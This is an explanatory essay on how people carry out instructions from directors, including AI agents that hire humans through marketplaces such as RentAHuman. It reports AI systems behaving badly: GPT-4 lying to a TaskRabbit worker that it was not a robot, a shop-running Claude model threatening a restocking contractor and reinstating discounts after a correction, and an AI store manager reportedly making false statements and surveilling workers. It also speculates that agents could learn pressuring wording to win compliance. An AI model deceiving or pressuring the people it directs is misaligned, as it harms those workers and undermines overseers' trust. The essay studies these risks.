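*Time pressure* gives people less chance to check an instruction or ask about it. Shaw and Nave gave half of the 485 people in another experiment only 30 seconds per puzzle. Their answers became less accurate, but they relied on the chatbot about as heavily as before. Nurses interviewed for *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses* described checking doctors' orders carefully, often in pairs, but sometimes falling back on routine when the ward was busy. Hofling's caller also claimed to be in a hurry. An AI agent can create the same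 pressure by setting a deadline, for example by telling the bookkeeper to reach the bank before three o'clock.

People sometimes speak up even under pressure. Simply Psychology describes a 2022 experiment in which 59 students watched an actor playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin. Of these students, 38 (64%) challenged him directly. The researchers were surprised to find that students given a heavier mental load challenged him more often.

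*Gradual escalation* leads people to take a step they would have refused if it had come first. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, a scientist told participants to give another person electric shocks, which were secretly fake. The machine had 30 switches, each 15 volts stronger than the last. In the best-known version, 65% of participants continued to 450 volts, the maximum. A participant who stopped at 300 volts would have had to explain, at least to themselves, why 285 had been acceptable.

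*Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists several explanations for Milgram's results, including the tendency to continue something once begun, surprise at the situation, and a social norm against openly defying an authority. Obedience does not require a series of escalating steps, because Hofling's nurses obeyed a single request. Such a series does not always lead people to obey, either, since only some of Milgram's 24 variations produced high obedience.

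Following small instructions can also build a habit of not asking why. *Nurses and subordination* reports interviews with 15 nurses who had given aversion therapy, a treatment meant to stop patients from being gay or cross-dressing. One nurse recalled lining up the beds so their wheels pointed the same way, without learning why. The nurse said the same of the therapy: "I didn't ask why – I just did it." People may form a similar habit with chatbots. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* describes users who begin by asking what to cook and gradually move on to decisions about careers and money.

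Each of these causes needs a different remedy. Extra time might help a hurried executor check an account number, but it would do nothing for one who has already spotted the problem and can't afford to lose the fee. Training people to speak up would help only those who already had an objection.

### When following is the sensible choice

Someone who knows little about a task and has a competent director is usually right to follow instructions, including some that seem odd. The undergraduates who scanned hearts after eight minutes of preparation did well because they moved the probe where the anaesthesiologist told them to. In the computer-based biology tests, novices who deferred more to the AI models tended to score higher.

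In the puzzle experiment, participants rejected 7.3% of the chatbot's correct answers and 20.2% of its wrong ones. If people rejected answers at the same rates when a chatbot was right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers they would reject about ten of the 50 wrong ones and about 69 of the 950 right ones. Counting the roughly 40 wrong answers they accepted and the 69 right ones they rejected, they would end up with at least 109 wrong answers, compared with 50 for someone who accepted everything.

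On an errand, unlike in a puzzle, a needless refusal may do much less harm than a harmful step. With the same numbers, a person would make 69 needless stops to prevent ten harmful steps, or about seven stops for each. Refusing whenever they felt this kind of doubt would be worthwhile if a harmful step did more than about seven times as much damage as a needless stop. Seven needless stops are easily worth it to prevent a gas explosion, but perhaps not to avoid buying the wrong brand of paint.

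If the chatbot were right 99% of the time and people's doubts were no more accurate than before, they would stop needlessly about 36 times for every harmful step they prevented. A sensible novice, even one who was neither lazy nor intimidated, would then usually follow an instruction despite doubting it, unless the possible harm was severe. As an AI agent's record improves, people have more reason to follow its instructions and become more likely to carry out any that are wrong.

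People who doubt an instruction can question it instead of refusing outright. Asking has a much smaller downside than refusing, so it can be worth doing even when the doubt is probably mistaken. Asking the director can expose a slip if it makes the director look again. It helps less when the director has misunderstood the situation, as when a surgical mentor has mistaken one duct for another. Someone else, such as a colleague, an electrician or the bank, may be better placed to answer, which is perhaps why access to colleagues mattered to Rank and Jacobson's nurses.

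The case for deference also depends on who the director is. Hofling's nurses could reasonably assume that doctors usually choose safe doses, and some doses above the limit on a label may be justified, but the nurses had no good reason to think the man on the telephone was a doctor. Similarly, a person who has heard that AI agents are accurate may know nothing about the particular agent messaging them or about its owner.

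A long record of accuracy is evidence only of an AI's competence. Someone who has made 100 deliveries for an AI agent, each to the right address, can reasonably trust it to get the next address right. Those deliveries give them much less reason to believe the next parcel is legal, especially if they never learned what was in the first 100.

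## How director and executor misunderstand each other

Dr Smith's order for an overdose and the surgeon's order to cut without burning were wrong when given. A correct instruction can also do harm if the executor misunderstands it. The executor may then think carefully about the step and still miss the problem, because they are judging a different instruction from the one the director gave.

### How two people come to think they agree

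*Common ground* is what two people both know, and know that they share, about the topic they are discussing. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people build it as they talk. One person says something, and the other accepts it by giving some sign of having understood. They move on once both believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand.

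The director and executor can both believe they understand each other when they don't. Suppose the AI agent that manages a block of flats sends someone to the boiler room again and guides them by text message. There are two red valves near the water tank, one in front of it and one behind.

1. The agent tells the executor to close the red valve by the tank. It means the one behind the tank, which is the only one on its plan of the building.
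2. The executor sees the valve in front and doesn't know there is another. Nothing seems unclear, so they ask nothing.
3. They close that valve and reply "Done."
4. The agent takes the reply, and the lack of any question, as a sign that the right valve is closed. It sends the next instruction.
5. The executor takes the next instruction, and the lack of any correction, as a sign that they closed the right valve.

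Each now takes the other's lack of objection as a sign that the step was done correctly. But the executor would have reported "Done" and received the same next instruction whichever valve they had closed.

Clark and Brennan warn that people who listened only for signs of misunderstanding would often accept things with little justification. In ordinary conversation, people also look for positive evidence of understanding, such as a nod or an answer that fits the question. "Done" is some positive evidence, but the executor could say it about either valve. If the executor had described the valve in their own words, perhaps as "the one next to the light switch", the agent might have noticed the mistake.

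A director can also name the object first and wait for a reply before saying what to do with it. Clark and Brennan quote an expert helping a novice assemble a pump. The expert described a spout as "the little one that looks like the end of an oil can", waited for an "okay" and only then explained where to put it. This is safer than giving the whole instruction at once, although the "okay" showed only that the novice had found a part that seemed to match.

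Checking also takes effort, more in some media than in others. Someone on the telephone can ask "this one?" in a second. Someone using text messages has to put down their tools and type, so they may be more inclined to guess. They can reread a text message, unlike speech, but rereading "the red valve by the tank" won't tell them about another valve they haven't seen.

People can also differ in how sure they want to be. In Clark and Brennan's example, a five-year-old thinks he understands how to work a machine, but his father has serious doubts and keeps testing him. A novice executor may feel as sure as the boy because they don't know which details matter.

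### Remote help with bicycles and Lego

Kraut, Miller and Siegel's *Collaboration in Performance of Physical Tasks* describes a 1996 experiment in which 60 students made three repairs to a bicycle, including adjusting the front brakes. All had an electronic manual. Some worked alone, while others could also talk to an expert in another room who had worked in a bicycle repair shop.

Students with an expert averaged 7.5 minutes per repair, compared with 16.5 minutes for those working alone. They were also more likely to finish all three repairs (93% vs. 62%), and their repairs earned more of the available quality points (79% vs. 51%).

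Some of the experts could see the work through a camera on the student's helmet. The video did not make the repairs measurably faster or better, but it changed how the pairs talked. Students described what they were doing or seeing about 55 times per session without video and 40 times with it. In one session without video, a student mistook one brake cable for another, and the expert corrected her. He later used her name for a small plate, the "horseshoe thingy", when he needed her to hook it up.

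That student had someone to talk to, but *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) tested what happens without a conversation. A director described ten Lego models, and a builder who could not see them tried to make copies. When the two could talk but the director couldn't see the builder's blocks, 5% of the copies contained a mistake. Another ten directors recorded their instructions. The builders who used these recordings could pause and rewind as often as they liked, but 39% of their copies were wrong.

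Letting the director watch the blocks mainly saved time. Pairs took about 90 seconds per model when the director could see the blocks and 194 seconds when the director couldn't, but their error rates were similar.

These results suggest that people can catch many misunderstandings without any expertise. The builders were students who knew nothing about the models, but being able to ask questions like "on top of the yellow one?" apparently helped them a lot. An AI agent that answers questions as the work proceeds should therefore cause fewer misunderstandings than one that sends a complete list of steps. But such questions only test whether the executor is doing what the director meant, so the pairs would have copied a badly designed model just as faithfully.

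A camera may not help, partly because it often shows the wrong thing. *Error and Coupling* describes two experiments in which a helper guided a worker in building Lego columns. The researchers compared three cameras. The first gave a fixed, wide view of the table. The second showed a close-up of whichever area the worker's hand was in, but ignored brief movements elsewhere. The third followed every movement of the hand to keep it in the centre of the picture.

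| Experiment | Camera | Average time, simple pieces | Average time, complex pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 participants | Fixed view | 250 seconds | 681 seconds |
| 24 participants | Moderately tied to the hand | 314 seconds | 463 seconds |
| 32 participants | Moderately tied to the hand | 347 seconds | 524 seconds |
| 32 participants | Followed every movement | 349 seconds | 664 seconds |

The moderately tied camera worked better than both of the others when the pieces were hard to describe. When the pieces were simple, it did no better than the camera that followed every movement and was slower than the fixed view. A good view matters less when a few words are enough to identify a piece.

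The pairs in the first experiment told the researchers when they thought each layer was complete. Seven mistakes got past both partners, six of them with the fixed view. In the second experiment, participants rated the camera that followed every movement as slightly more useful, although it was slower for complex pieces. They also found it more predictable, which may explain the preference. People can evidently misjudge how well they are communicating, so an executor who reports that an AI agent's guidance was perfectly clear may still have misunderstood it.

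### When words and pointer disagree

Pointing gives a director another way to identify an object, but it also adds a source of mistakes. Semsar, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *How Trainees Use the Information from Telepointers in Remote Instruction*, filmed 12 surgical trainees as they practised part of a gallbladder operation on a model. An experienced surgeon behind a divider talked to them and moved a green dot over their video picture.

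The surgeon once told a trainee to slide an instrument under the blood vessel, but accidentally let the dot drift onto the duct beside it. The trainee grabbed the duct, and the surgeon immediately said it was the wrong structure. Another time the dot was wrong and the trainee followed the spoken instruction, but Semsar and colleagues saw trainees give priority to the dot more often than to the words.

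These slips are informative because telementoring researchers have not deliberately given trainees wrong instructions. Half of the instruction was right and half was wrong, so the trainee could in principle have noticed the conflict and asked which one the surgeon meant, but the trainee who grabbed the duct did not ask. Semsar and colleagues suggest that the trainee had too much to take in at once and followed whatever stood out most. They studied only one trainer and did not count how often each kind of response occurred, so the examples can't be used to estimate a rate.

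Most trainees asked for confirmation before clipping or cutting, which they could not undo, but not before grabbing or separating tissue. One put the tips of the scissors on the marked spot and asked, "right here?" Asking gives the surgeon a chance to notice that the dot has drifted, but it wouldn't reveal that he had mistaken one structure for another.

Some of the same researchers also compared trainees whose trainer was with them and trainees guided remotely, with both groups using the same pointing technology. To the researchers' surprise, the remote trainees rated the quality of the instruction higher. In *Quality of and Attention to Instructions in Telementoring*, Semsar, McGowan and colleagues (2020) suggest that this was because the remote trainees changed their behaviour and paid more attention to the instructions.

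Paying more attention to the director helps when the director is right, but it may leave a person with less attention for the work itself, making them less likely to notice that something is wrong. This is only an inference, since the study was about the quality of instruction, not how many of the trainer's mistakes the trainees caught. The opposite is also possible, because someone who listens closely is better placed to notice that two instructions contradict each other. Researchers could test this on a model by deliberately letting the pointer drift and counting how often nearby and remote trainees object.

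If the inference is correct, it probably also applies to people guided by an AI agent. An executor with earbuds in and a phone in one hand may follow each message closely but rarely look around the room.

### How the wording of an instruction changes what people do

When a caller reports that someone has collapsed and isn't breathing, the emergency dispatcher tries to talk the caller through chest compressions. The caller is usually frightened and has little training, and the dispatcher has a very good reason to want them to comply.

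The dispatcher's wording appears to have a large effect on whether callers agree to do chest compressions. Callers agreed 97% of the time when the dispatcher said compressions were "going to" happen, 84% when the dispatcher said callers "needed" or "had" to do them, and 43% when the dispatcher asked whether callers wanted to. The 2025 review *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* reports these figures from Riou and colleagues. Dispatchers may have used softer words with callers who already sounded reluctant, which could explain part of the gap.

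People can agree to an instruction and still carry it out wrongly. Hölzing, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2023), in *Potential to enhance telephone cardiopulmonary resuscitation with improved instructions*, note that it is still hard to ensure that callers do what the dispatcher intends. They ran 48 simulated emergencies to test a new German wording for one step, in which the caller checks whether the person is breathing.

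"We're going to start compressions" works well because it doesn't invite the caller to decide. That is almost certainly the right choice when someone's heart has stopped. But the wording is the same whether or not compressions are needed, so it would presumably also make people more willing to follow a mistaken instruction. An AI agent whose developers reward it for completed errands could learn to write "you're going to take this to the bank" instead of "could you take this to the bank?" Its executors would then refuse less often without understanding their instructions any better.

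### What a readback confirms

A *readback* means repeating an instruction to its sender to catch transmission errors. People do this without training when exact details matter. Clark and Brennan report that callers who asked British telephone operators for a number repeated it back more than 70% of the time.

Pilots routinely repeat a controller's instructions back to the controller. Even so, communication errors were among the top five contributing factors in 256 reports from the US Federal Aviation Administration, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2001). A *readback/hearback error* occurs when a pilot repeats an instruction incorrectly and the controller fails to correct it.

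In 386 reports of communication errors between pilots and controllers, the most common contributing factors were similar call signs on the same frequency, pilots' expectations and heavy controller workload. A pilot who expects a certain instruction may accept it even though the controller said something else. The most common result was an aircraft at the wrong altitude, and some pilots landed on the wrong runway. These reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often readbacks work.

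Suppose an aircraft should climb to 8,000 feet, because another one is flying at 9,000.

| What goes wrong | What the controller says | What the pilot repeats | Can the readback expose the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot mishears | 8,000 | 9,000 | Yes, if the controller is listening |
| The controller misspeaks | 9,000 | 9,000 | Yes, if the controller notices the slip |
| The controller has forgotten the other aircraft | 9,000 | 9,000 | No |

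In the last two rows, the pilot correctly reads back a dangerous instruction. A controller who misspoke can catch the wrong number in the readback but may miss it again, which aviation researchers call a type II hearback error. A controller who forgot about the other aircraft will hear the number they meant to say, and the correct readback may make them more confident.

An AI agent might send a bookkeeper to the bank to make a payment. If the bookkeeper reads the account number back digit by digit, the agent can be sure that the money will go to the account it named. But if the agent took that number from a forged invoice, the readback helps the money reach the thief's account.

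A bare readback is even less useful over text, which already removes most of the risk of mishearing. The executor can copy an account number from the message without reading it. The agent would learn more from a reply that includes something it didn't send, such as the account holder's name on the bank's screen.

### When the director depends on the executor's reports

An AI agent may know only what the executor tells it, whereas an air traffic controller usually has radar. In the boiler room, for example, the agent might ask whether the boiler's small pilot flame is lit. The executor looks through the wrong window, sees no flame and answers no. The agent reasons soundly from this false report, so it gives instructions that would be right if the boiler had gone out but are wrong for one that is still lit.

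Something similar can happen in an emergency call. According to the 2025 review of dispatcher-assisted resuscitation, callers said the patient was already dead in about 20% of calls about cardiac arrest. Of these callers, 38% refused to attempt resuscitation, compared with 10% of the others. Some may have been right, but the dispatcher can't see the patient to check, so both of them have to decide based on what the caller reports.

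A novice may also leave out the most important fact because they don't know it matters. The executor never mentioned the other red valve because they hadn't seen it, but someone who had might also have kept quiet, assuming the agent knew about it.

Experts can also misread a distant scene. Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2006), in *Challenges to Grounding in Human-Robot Collaboration*, observed scientists in Pittsburgh using a rover in Chile, where an engineering team looked after it. Over two weeks, the scientists made errors in the commands they sent and in how they interpreted the rover's data. Stubbs and colleagues attribute these errors to distance and to the two teams' different professional backgrounds. The scientists lacked common ground with the engineers and the rover.

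In *Lost in Instructions*, Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) studied seven blind people who used AI to follow product manuals, a case where communication was poor in both directions. Participants were asked to assemble a desk organiser and a ring light, and to set a lamp timer and an alarm clock. They photographed the manuals and parts with their phones, and asked tools such as ChatGPT and Be My AI to turn the printed steps into instructions they could follow by touch.

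On average, participants got 48% of the steps right for the ring light, 11% for the desk organiser, 11% for setting up the timer and none for setting up the alarm clock. Nobody completed any of the steps for fixing the timer or the alarm clock after the researchers had introduced a fault. Only one of the 28 attempts at a whole task succeeded.

The scoring was strict because a single error made all later steps count as wrong. Someone with a two-in-three chance of getting each step right would score only about 47% on a three-step task. The ring-light result is therefore less bad than it looks, but the alarm-clock results are bad even after allowing for the strict scoring.

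Much of the trouble came from the instructions. Even when participants said they were blind and asked for something they could feel, about 80% of the replies relied on colours, labels or references to figures. In one case ChatGPT called a wooden board "a metal mesh". Participants spent 20% to 30% of their time asking for clarification. One of them wrote "What the heck is A and B?" after repeated references to lettered parts.

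Participants' reports to the AI were poor too. Their photographs were out of focus, badly framed or partly covered by a hand. The tools sometimes told participants that an image was cut off without explaining how to fix it. Less experienced users also called parts by names that matched neither the manual nor the AI's earlier replies, so the AI had to guess which part they were holding.

When participants got stuck, a researcher stepped in and described how each part felt, gave one step at a time and waited for the participant to say "Next." Participants then needed nearly 80% fewer clarifications than with the AI tools. But the researcher had the advantage of seeing the parts in the participant's hands and already knowing how they fitted together, so the study can't show how much of the failure came from the AI's wording and how much from what it could see.

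The participant who completed a task was a former carpenter. He also got three of the four steps right on the desk organiser, where everyone else scored zero. His knowledge of how parts fit together made up for gaps in the instructions, but that knowledge didn't help him with the timer or the clock. An executor who knows the job can apparently correct a bad instruction as well as reject it, but only within their own field.

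Sighted executors would avoid many of these difficulties, and newer AI models may interpret photographs better. A live camera would also help if it pointed at the right thing. But an agent that didn't know to ask about a valve behind a tank would still miss it.

### Telling whose mistake it was

Suppose an agent tells an executor to close the red valve by the tank. The executor finds a red valve there, closes it and replies "Done," but it is the wrong valve and the basement floods. The executor can truthfully say that they did exactly what the agent asked. The instruction would have been safe if the agent's plan of the building, which shows only one red valve by the tank, had been accurate. When the owner reads the messages afterwards, the instruction looks sensible given the plan, so the executor seems to have been careless.

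In Clark and Krych's recorded condition, the least successful pair got all ten models wrong, with 53% of the blocks out of place or of the wrong kind. The researchers then gave the same recording to a different builder, who got nine models and 47% of the blocks wrong. Since the second builder did about as badly as the first, the director was probably to blame.

An investigator could do the same in the boiler room by showing the message to several people and seeing which valve each one reached for. But an errand usually happens only once, and the scene may have changed by the time anyone investigates. The messages don't record what the executor could see or which object they had in mind.

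A misunderstanding can also hide the director's mistake. Suppose the agent's plan is wrong, and it tells the executor to close a valve that should stay open. The executor misreads the message and happens to close the right one. The heating works, so nobody finds out that the agent made a mistake. The agent may then send the same instruction to another person, who may understand it and close the wrong valve.

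## AI agents that hire people who see only one step

Someone who picks up a single task from an online marketplace may not know who their director is or what the result is for, whereas the executor in the boiler room knows which building they are in and roughly what the job is for. Researchers have looked most closely at RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026.

### Who posts the tasks on RentAHuman

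On RentAHuman, somebody lists a task and a price, people apply, and the site holds the money until the poster approves the work. Either a person or an AI agent can do the hiring. An agent can use the site's programming interface, or the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools), to search for people by skill and location, book them and follow the job.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, measured how often posters used these software channels. On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site opened, they collected the 303 task listings that were public. Posters had submitted 99 of these (32.7%) through a software channel and the rest through the ordinary website. The median pay was $25 per worker.

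Mehta and Deshkumar point out that a listing posted through a software channel may come from an AI agent acting on its own, an agent supervised by a person, or a person using the channel directly. They found signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart and under three different names. Some listings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that seems more likely to come from software than from a person. But a simple script could produce the same signs without any AI. An AI agent operating a web browser would look like an ordinary visitor, so Mehta and Deshkumar treat 32.7% as a minimum for automated posting.

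The workers could not make even this rough distinction. The site's records labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including every one that had used a software channel. Workers also saw only the description of their own task.

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from 31 May, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and found more varied labels than an earlier count did.

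| | 20 February 2026 | 31 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Listings studied | 303 | 779 |
| Poster labelled human | 300 (99%) | 676 (87%) |
| Poster labelled agent or bot | 0 | 72 (9%) |
| Other labels | 3 (1%) | 31 (4%) |

Posters choose these labels or the site assigns them, and YeckehZaare found no public information to verify them. The 72 agent or bot listings appeared under only 20 names. These listings asked for physical action more often than the human ones did (75% compared with 45%), as one would expect if agents hire people because the agents have no bodies. But a few busy posters could have produced most of that difference, and YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis.

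Posters asked for proof of identity in 31% of the 779 listings and for photographs in 37%. A poster may therefore learn a worker's name and face while the worker learns nothing verifiable about the poster. In surgical telementoring, the mentor also does most of the checking, but the trainee at least knows who the mentor is.

### How much work AI agents give people

In early December 2026, RentAHuman's home page advertised more than 787,000 profiles, compared with the 539,000 registered workers the site reported in February. The page did not list how many jobs had been completed, and a profile shows only that somebody signed up.

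Other evidence suggests that these workers have little work to share. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing in that time. *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* (Parolari, 2026) reports that some users had received few offers or had trouble getting paid. Posters or the site had already cancelled more than half of the listings that YeckehZaare studied. Two rival marketplaces had a combined total of one open or past listing in May, and only four in August.

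People also still do most of the hiring. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) quotes RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, as saying that most listings come from humans "who run or use agents". One customer, an artist in Budapest, paid somebody $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them, though the artist had done the hiring.

Pérez Colomé also describes a job in Porto, Portugal, that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing gave no reason, but somebody did it. The job was probably a stunt, and one case can't show how many people would have declined. Still, the worker accepted a task whose purpose they could not have known, which should worry anyone who relies on hired people to stop a harmful plan.

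### The worker who asked whether GPT-4 was a robot

An AI model had already obtained a stranger's help in a test three years earlier. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could gather resources and act independently. During the test, GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, with a researcher helping it operate the site.

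According to OpenAI's published account, the worker asked, apparently half joking, whether they were talking to a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle. GPT-4 answered that it was not a robot and that it had poor eyesight. The worker then supplied the solution.

The worker was right to suspect that the customer was software, and needed no technical training to do so, because a CAPTCHA exists to tell people from software and the customer couldn't solve one. But the worker asked the AI directing the work, which was the one party with a reason to lie. Its lie was believable enough to remove the worker's suspicion, so the worker did not refuse the task.

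This exchange shows that an executor who questions the director can't rely on the answer to reveal what the director is hiding. But it is only one exchange, and GPT-4 is long out of date, so we can't infer from it how often workers ask such questions or how often current models would answer them falsely.

### Shops managed by AI models

People who work around an AI every day are much better placed to oversee it than someone hired for one task. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the safety startup Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock and set the prices, and people from Andon Labs filled the shelves when it asked.

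Anthropic's account of the experiment describes several mistakes that people caught. The model referred to a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to look for another restocking service. A customer asked why it offered Anthropic's employees a discount when nearly all its customers were Anthropic's employees. The model announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

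In a later phase of the experiment, the model favored a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance. It dropped the idea after a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

These people could correct the model because they knew who worked at Andon Labs, who the customers were and, in one case, an obscure law. A stranger hired to carry one box of drinks upstairs would have known none of this. A correction can also fail after the director has accepted it, as happened with the discounts. Someone had to be there the following week to see that they were back.

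People around an AI manager can make its decisions worse as well as better. When a similar vending machine operated in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists persuaded the AI to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

In 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. It signed a three-year lease, gave $100,000 to an AI manager named Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to make a profit. Luna interviewed and chose two shop assistants. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the AI's name, says it makes dozens of decisions a day. Most involve no human, and Luna consults "the Board" when it gets stuck.

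The best-documented correction there involved an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) explains that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Luna gave the employee warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out.

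In this case, the owner, Andon Labs, provided the oversight. Its staff could look at the rules, the attendance record and the conversation logs together, and they had the authority to act on what they saw. The shop assistants may well have noticed that a colleague kept arriving late, but they had no authority over Luna.

Luna made other mistakes. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry with an AI-written summary in the intergovernmental organisation's database of AI incidents, lists false statements about the store, surveillance of employees and a mistaken attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. Knowing who first noticed each of these would help show how much the assistants themselves contributed to oversight.

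Andon Labs formally employs the assistants, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, according to Fortune (2026). Unlike people paid by the errand, they can question a strange instruction without losing that day's pay.

Andon Labs also has an AI-run café in Stockholm, where the AI manager advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the job offers. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café logs fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the cost of running the AI equals or exceeds the takings. An owner can see such a failure in the accounts even if every instruction to the barista was reasonable, but the accounts would not show harm to someone outside the business.

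### The argument from divided tasks

The people in these shops saw enough of the business to recognise some mistakes. A director could arrange matters so that nobody did. The pessimistic argument about hired executors runs as follows:

1. A harmful project can consist of steps that each look harmless.
2. Each executor sees only one step.
3. Only the director sees how the steps fit together.
4. A person can refuse a step because of the harm only if they can see that it contributes to the harm.
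5. So no executor can refuse on the ground of the harm.

The conclusion follows for any project that meets all the premises. The premise about refusal is hard to dispute, since it is close to what Sterz and colleagues mean by epistemic access. The other premises hold for only some projects. The argument therefore describes a worst case, and how close real projects come to it is still unsettled.

The director can divide a harmful project between two people by accident, as the AI agent did when it told the tenant to switch on the circuit the handyman was repairing.

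An executor may still refuse for some other reason, such as low pay or a dislike of unexplained errands. Refusing every task without a stated purpose might even separate harmful tasks from harmless ones fairly well, if honest posters usually explain themselves. But that rule would have stopped the walk around the Porto square, which was probably harmless, and a dishonest director could get around it by inventing a purpose.

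### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

In February 2017, two women approached Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's airport and put a nerve agent on his face. He died soon afterwards. The women may have believed a made-up explanation of what they were doing.

The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a video show. By their account, men posing as producers had recruited them separately and had already paid them to play similar, harmless tricks on strangers. Several North Korean suspects flew out of Malaysia on the day of the killing.

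Malaysia's police chief rejected this account. He argued that the women must have known the liquid was poisonous, because they went to wash their hands immediately. No court settled what the women had believed. In 2019 prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against Aisyah, and Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser offence.

If the women told the truth, the case fits most of the argument. They saw only their own part of a plan that the organisers saw in full, and they had no reason to think that anyone would die. The earlier pranks would have reassured them, much as 100 correct deliveries might reassure a courier about the next parcel.

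But the case does not fit the premise that each step looks harmless. Putting a liquid on a stranger's face without asking is objectionable even as a joke, but the story about a video show made it seem acceptable. The organisers also did not need to divide the killing into innocent pieces, because the women's step was the killing. The women were more like the courier with a sealed parcel than like fifty people who each do a small part of a plan.

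The pessimistic argument is too narrow here, because a false purpose can hide harm as effectively as dividing the task can, and can hide even the final and most dangerous act. It also defeats a natural remedy, having the people carrying out the task tell each other what they know. If Aisyah and Huong had discussed the job beforehand, each would have told the other it was a prank.

If the police were right, the women knew the liquid was dangerous and failed to refuse. Whether or not they knew, having two people carry out the plan did not protect Kim.

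### Where the premises can fail

Many harmful steps look wrong on their face. Mehta and Deshkumar separately judged whether each of the 303 listings was relevant to security, and disagreed about only 24. The abuse they found fell into six categories: account fraud, impersonation, gathering information about places or people, manipulating social media, bypassing authentication, and referral fraud. If two researchers can recognise such tasks from a short description, workers can presumably recognise some of them too.

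People may recognise that a task is dubious and still not refuse it. One account-fraud listing attracted 87 applications, about three times the site's median. Its appearance evidently didn't deter all the applicants, though some may not have read it closely, and applying for a job is not the same as completing it.

Counting suspicious listings also can't show how common divided projects are, because the count would miss any step that looked harmless, even if it was part of a seriously harmful project. Some of the information-gathering tasks that were counted looked almost harmless, since they were routine enquiries that anyone might make. Mehta and Deshkumar counted them because of what they could contribute to, without evidence that anyone intended harm.

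Executors can sometimes see more than one step, either because they do several or because they talk to each other. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, and only someone who knows about two particular steps can work out its purpose. If 50 people do one step each and never speak, nobody will work it out. If five people do ten steps each, assigned at random, the chance that one person gets both is 9 in 49, or about 18%. A director who knows which two steps are revealing can reduce that chance to zero by giving them to different people.

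Workers could undo that precaution by talking to each other, but strangers need a way to find each other first. Employees in a shop can talk at lunch, while workers on RentAHuman may live in different countries and have no contact except with the poster. YeckehZaare mentions tools that other online workers have used to expose how the people who hire them behave and to act together. Such a tool would let a worker warn others about a poster, unless the poster changed names, as the account with three names could.

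A worker with local knowledge can recognise a purpose that the director left out. Suppose an AI agent hires someone to photograph the side door of a house. A stranger would see an ordinary door, but someone who lives in the street may know that the house is a refuge for women hiding from violent partners, and would understand at once why the photograph might be dangerous. The agent can't easily prevent workers from realising this, because it may not know what the neighbours know.

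This safeguard depends on hiring someone local. More than nine in ten of the February listings allowed remote work, and a remote worker brings no knowledge of the place. The remote share was probably lower by May, when nearly half of the listings involved physical action, although the two studies measured different things.

The AI agent directing the work may not see the whole project either. Luna, for example, forgot a policy it had written itself. An agent may also be carrying out one part of a plan that its owner has divided among several agents, in which case it is as poorly placed to judge the whole as the people it hires. A project that nobody sees as a whole can still do harm, and nobody would then know enough to stop it because of that harm.

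### What a platform can see

The strongest objection to the argument is that if a director posts all 50 steps on one site, the site's operator has a record of every one. Mehta and Deshkumar could group listings by account, compare their wording and measure the time between them using only public data, none of which a worker looking at one task could do.

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple screening would catch the abuse they had found. They wrote seven rules that search a listing for suspicious terms or compare its pay with the number of people wanted. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, 51 of which the researchers classed as abuse. They found no sign that the site was applying such checks at the time.

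The result is encouraging because it suggests that basic screening takes little effort, but it overstates how well the rules would work elsewhere. Mehta and Deshkumar tested the rules on the same 303 listings they had read and labelled before writing them. They also added two listings to the abuse count when they looked again at what the rules had flagged. Their six categories contain at most 35 different listings, so at least 16 of the 51 have no category.

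One of the 252 acceptable listings was wrongly flagged, a false positive rate of 0.4%, but with so few listings the true rate could be around 2%. Mehta and Deshkumar also left obvious tests and spam out of the count. Even at 2%, a platform could have a person look at each flagged task before publishing it.

A more serious limitation is that the rules examine listings one at a time, so they can only catch a task that looks wrong by itself, which a worker might also have caught. The rule that flagged the most listings, 35 of the 52, looked for posters who wanted many people at low pay. It would miss a plan that needs only one person for each step, at ordinary pay.

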